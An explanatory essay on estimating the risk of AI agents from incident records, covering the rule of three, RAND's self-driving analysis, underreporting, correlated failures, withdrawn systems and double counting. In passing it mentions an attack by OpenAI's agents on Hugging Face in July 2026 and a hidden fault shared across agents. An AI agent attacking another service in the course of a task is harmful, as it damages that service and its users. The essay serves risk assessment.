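Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how large the risk could still be. If each action has a probability *p* of causing a certain failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent actions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

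*p* = 3 / *n*

Under the rule of three, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 / *n* after *n* actions with no failures. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Suppose AI agents have taken 10 million actions of some kind without a disaster. The true rate could still be 3 in 10 million. If agents later take 10 billion such actions a year, that rate would mean 3,000 disasters a year. Rescaling the past record gives an estimate of zero, but the record is compatible with anything from zero to 3,000 disasters a year.

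Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers, who caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At the 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths, the fleet would need about 252 million miles. Waymo's total of more than 220 million miles would therefore fall slightly short even if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash.

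The rule assumes that someone would have recorded any failure. If only one failure in ten is recorded, the upper limit is ten times higher, and the 3,000 disasters a year become 30,000. The rule also assumes that the actions are independent, but ten million actions by agents running on the same model may amount to a single test of whether that model has a certain hidden fault. For a shared failure that could happen at any time, years are a better unit than actions, and two years without such a failure still allow a rate as high as 1.5 a year.

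Some failures have no past cases because agents had no opportunity to cause them. Trout and colleagues point out that companies do not deploy them for tasks that agents cannot do at all. The length of task that agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so companies keep giving them new kinds of work. An agent that could not run a payment system in 2024 caused no payment failures that year. Its exposure was also zero, so calculating a scale factor would require dividing by zero.

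The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how quickly a gap in the record can matter. Trout and colleagues list four types of failure by AI agents and illustrate three with real events. For the fourth type, failures that arise when agents interact, they had only an experiment in which two agents each correctly identified a scam and then became overconfident because they agreed. An analyst who had rescaled the record as it stood at the start of 2026 would probably have found no case comparable to the attack.

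Estimating these risks requires other evidence, such as tests, engineering models and expert judgement. This can work even with very few losses. Trout and colleagues describe the pricing of nuclear insurance as remarkably accurate by the 1970s, despite very limited data. They propose that tests of each AI system play a similar role, alongside whatever claims history exists. But AI systems can change faster than nuclear plants, so a system that passes a test in January may run on a different model by June.

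### When the raw record is too high

Rapid growth in use usually makes the raw record of losses a safe lower bound on present risk, but not for a system that its owner has withdrawn. Cruise stopped operating its robotaxis after one of them struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet in October 2023. The expected loss from new crashes by Cruise's cars is now zero because they are no longer in use. The crash is still relevant to robotaxis in general because other companies have expanded, although their cars may not share the fault.

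Withdrawing an AI system works only if somebody controls it. Uber could suspend all its self-driving operations after a fatal crash in 2018 because it owned the cars. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with deepfake software, which users had copied thousands of times on GitHub before any authority tried to control it. Deleting the original leaves those copies in use, so past harm from such software remains relevant even after the project has closed.

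Double counting can also inflate the record. The OECD's monitor processes news in four-day windows, so it may count an injury and a lawsuit months later as two incidents. Mengesha and colleagues still consider such a database a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because so many incidents go unreported. Their reasoning is less convincing for a rare and widely covered harm, such as a death that leads to years of litigation.

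Losses also depend on luck. A year can pass without any shared failure, so a lower bound on the expected loss is not a lower bound on the loss in every year. Rescaling from a year without one alone would also be a mistake, because the result would be zero.

An unusually bad year causes the opposite error. If losses in 2023 were three times their expected level, the rescaled record would be a lower bound on the expected loss in 2025 only if the recorded share was below about 7%, instead of 20%. Analysts who start from a famous incident are especially prone to this error, because incidents often become famous for causing unusually large losses. Averaging several years helps, as long as the analyst first rescales each year to the same level of use. Otherwise the most recent years dominate the average simply because people used AI more.
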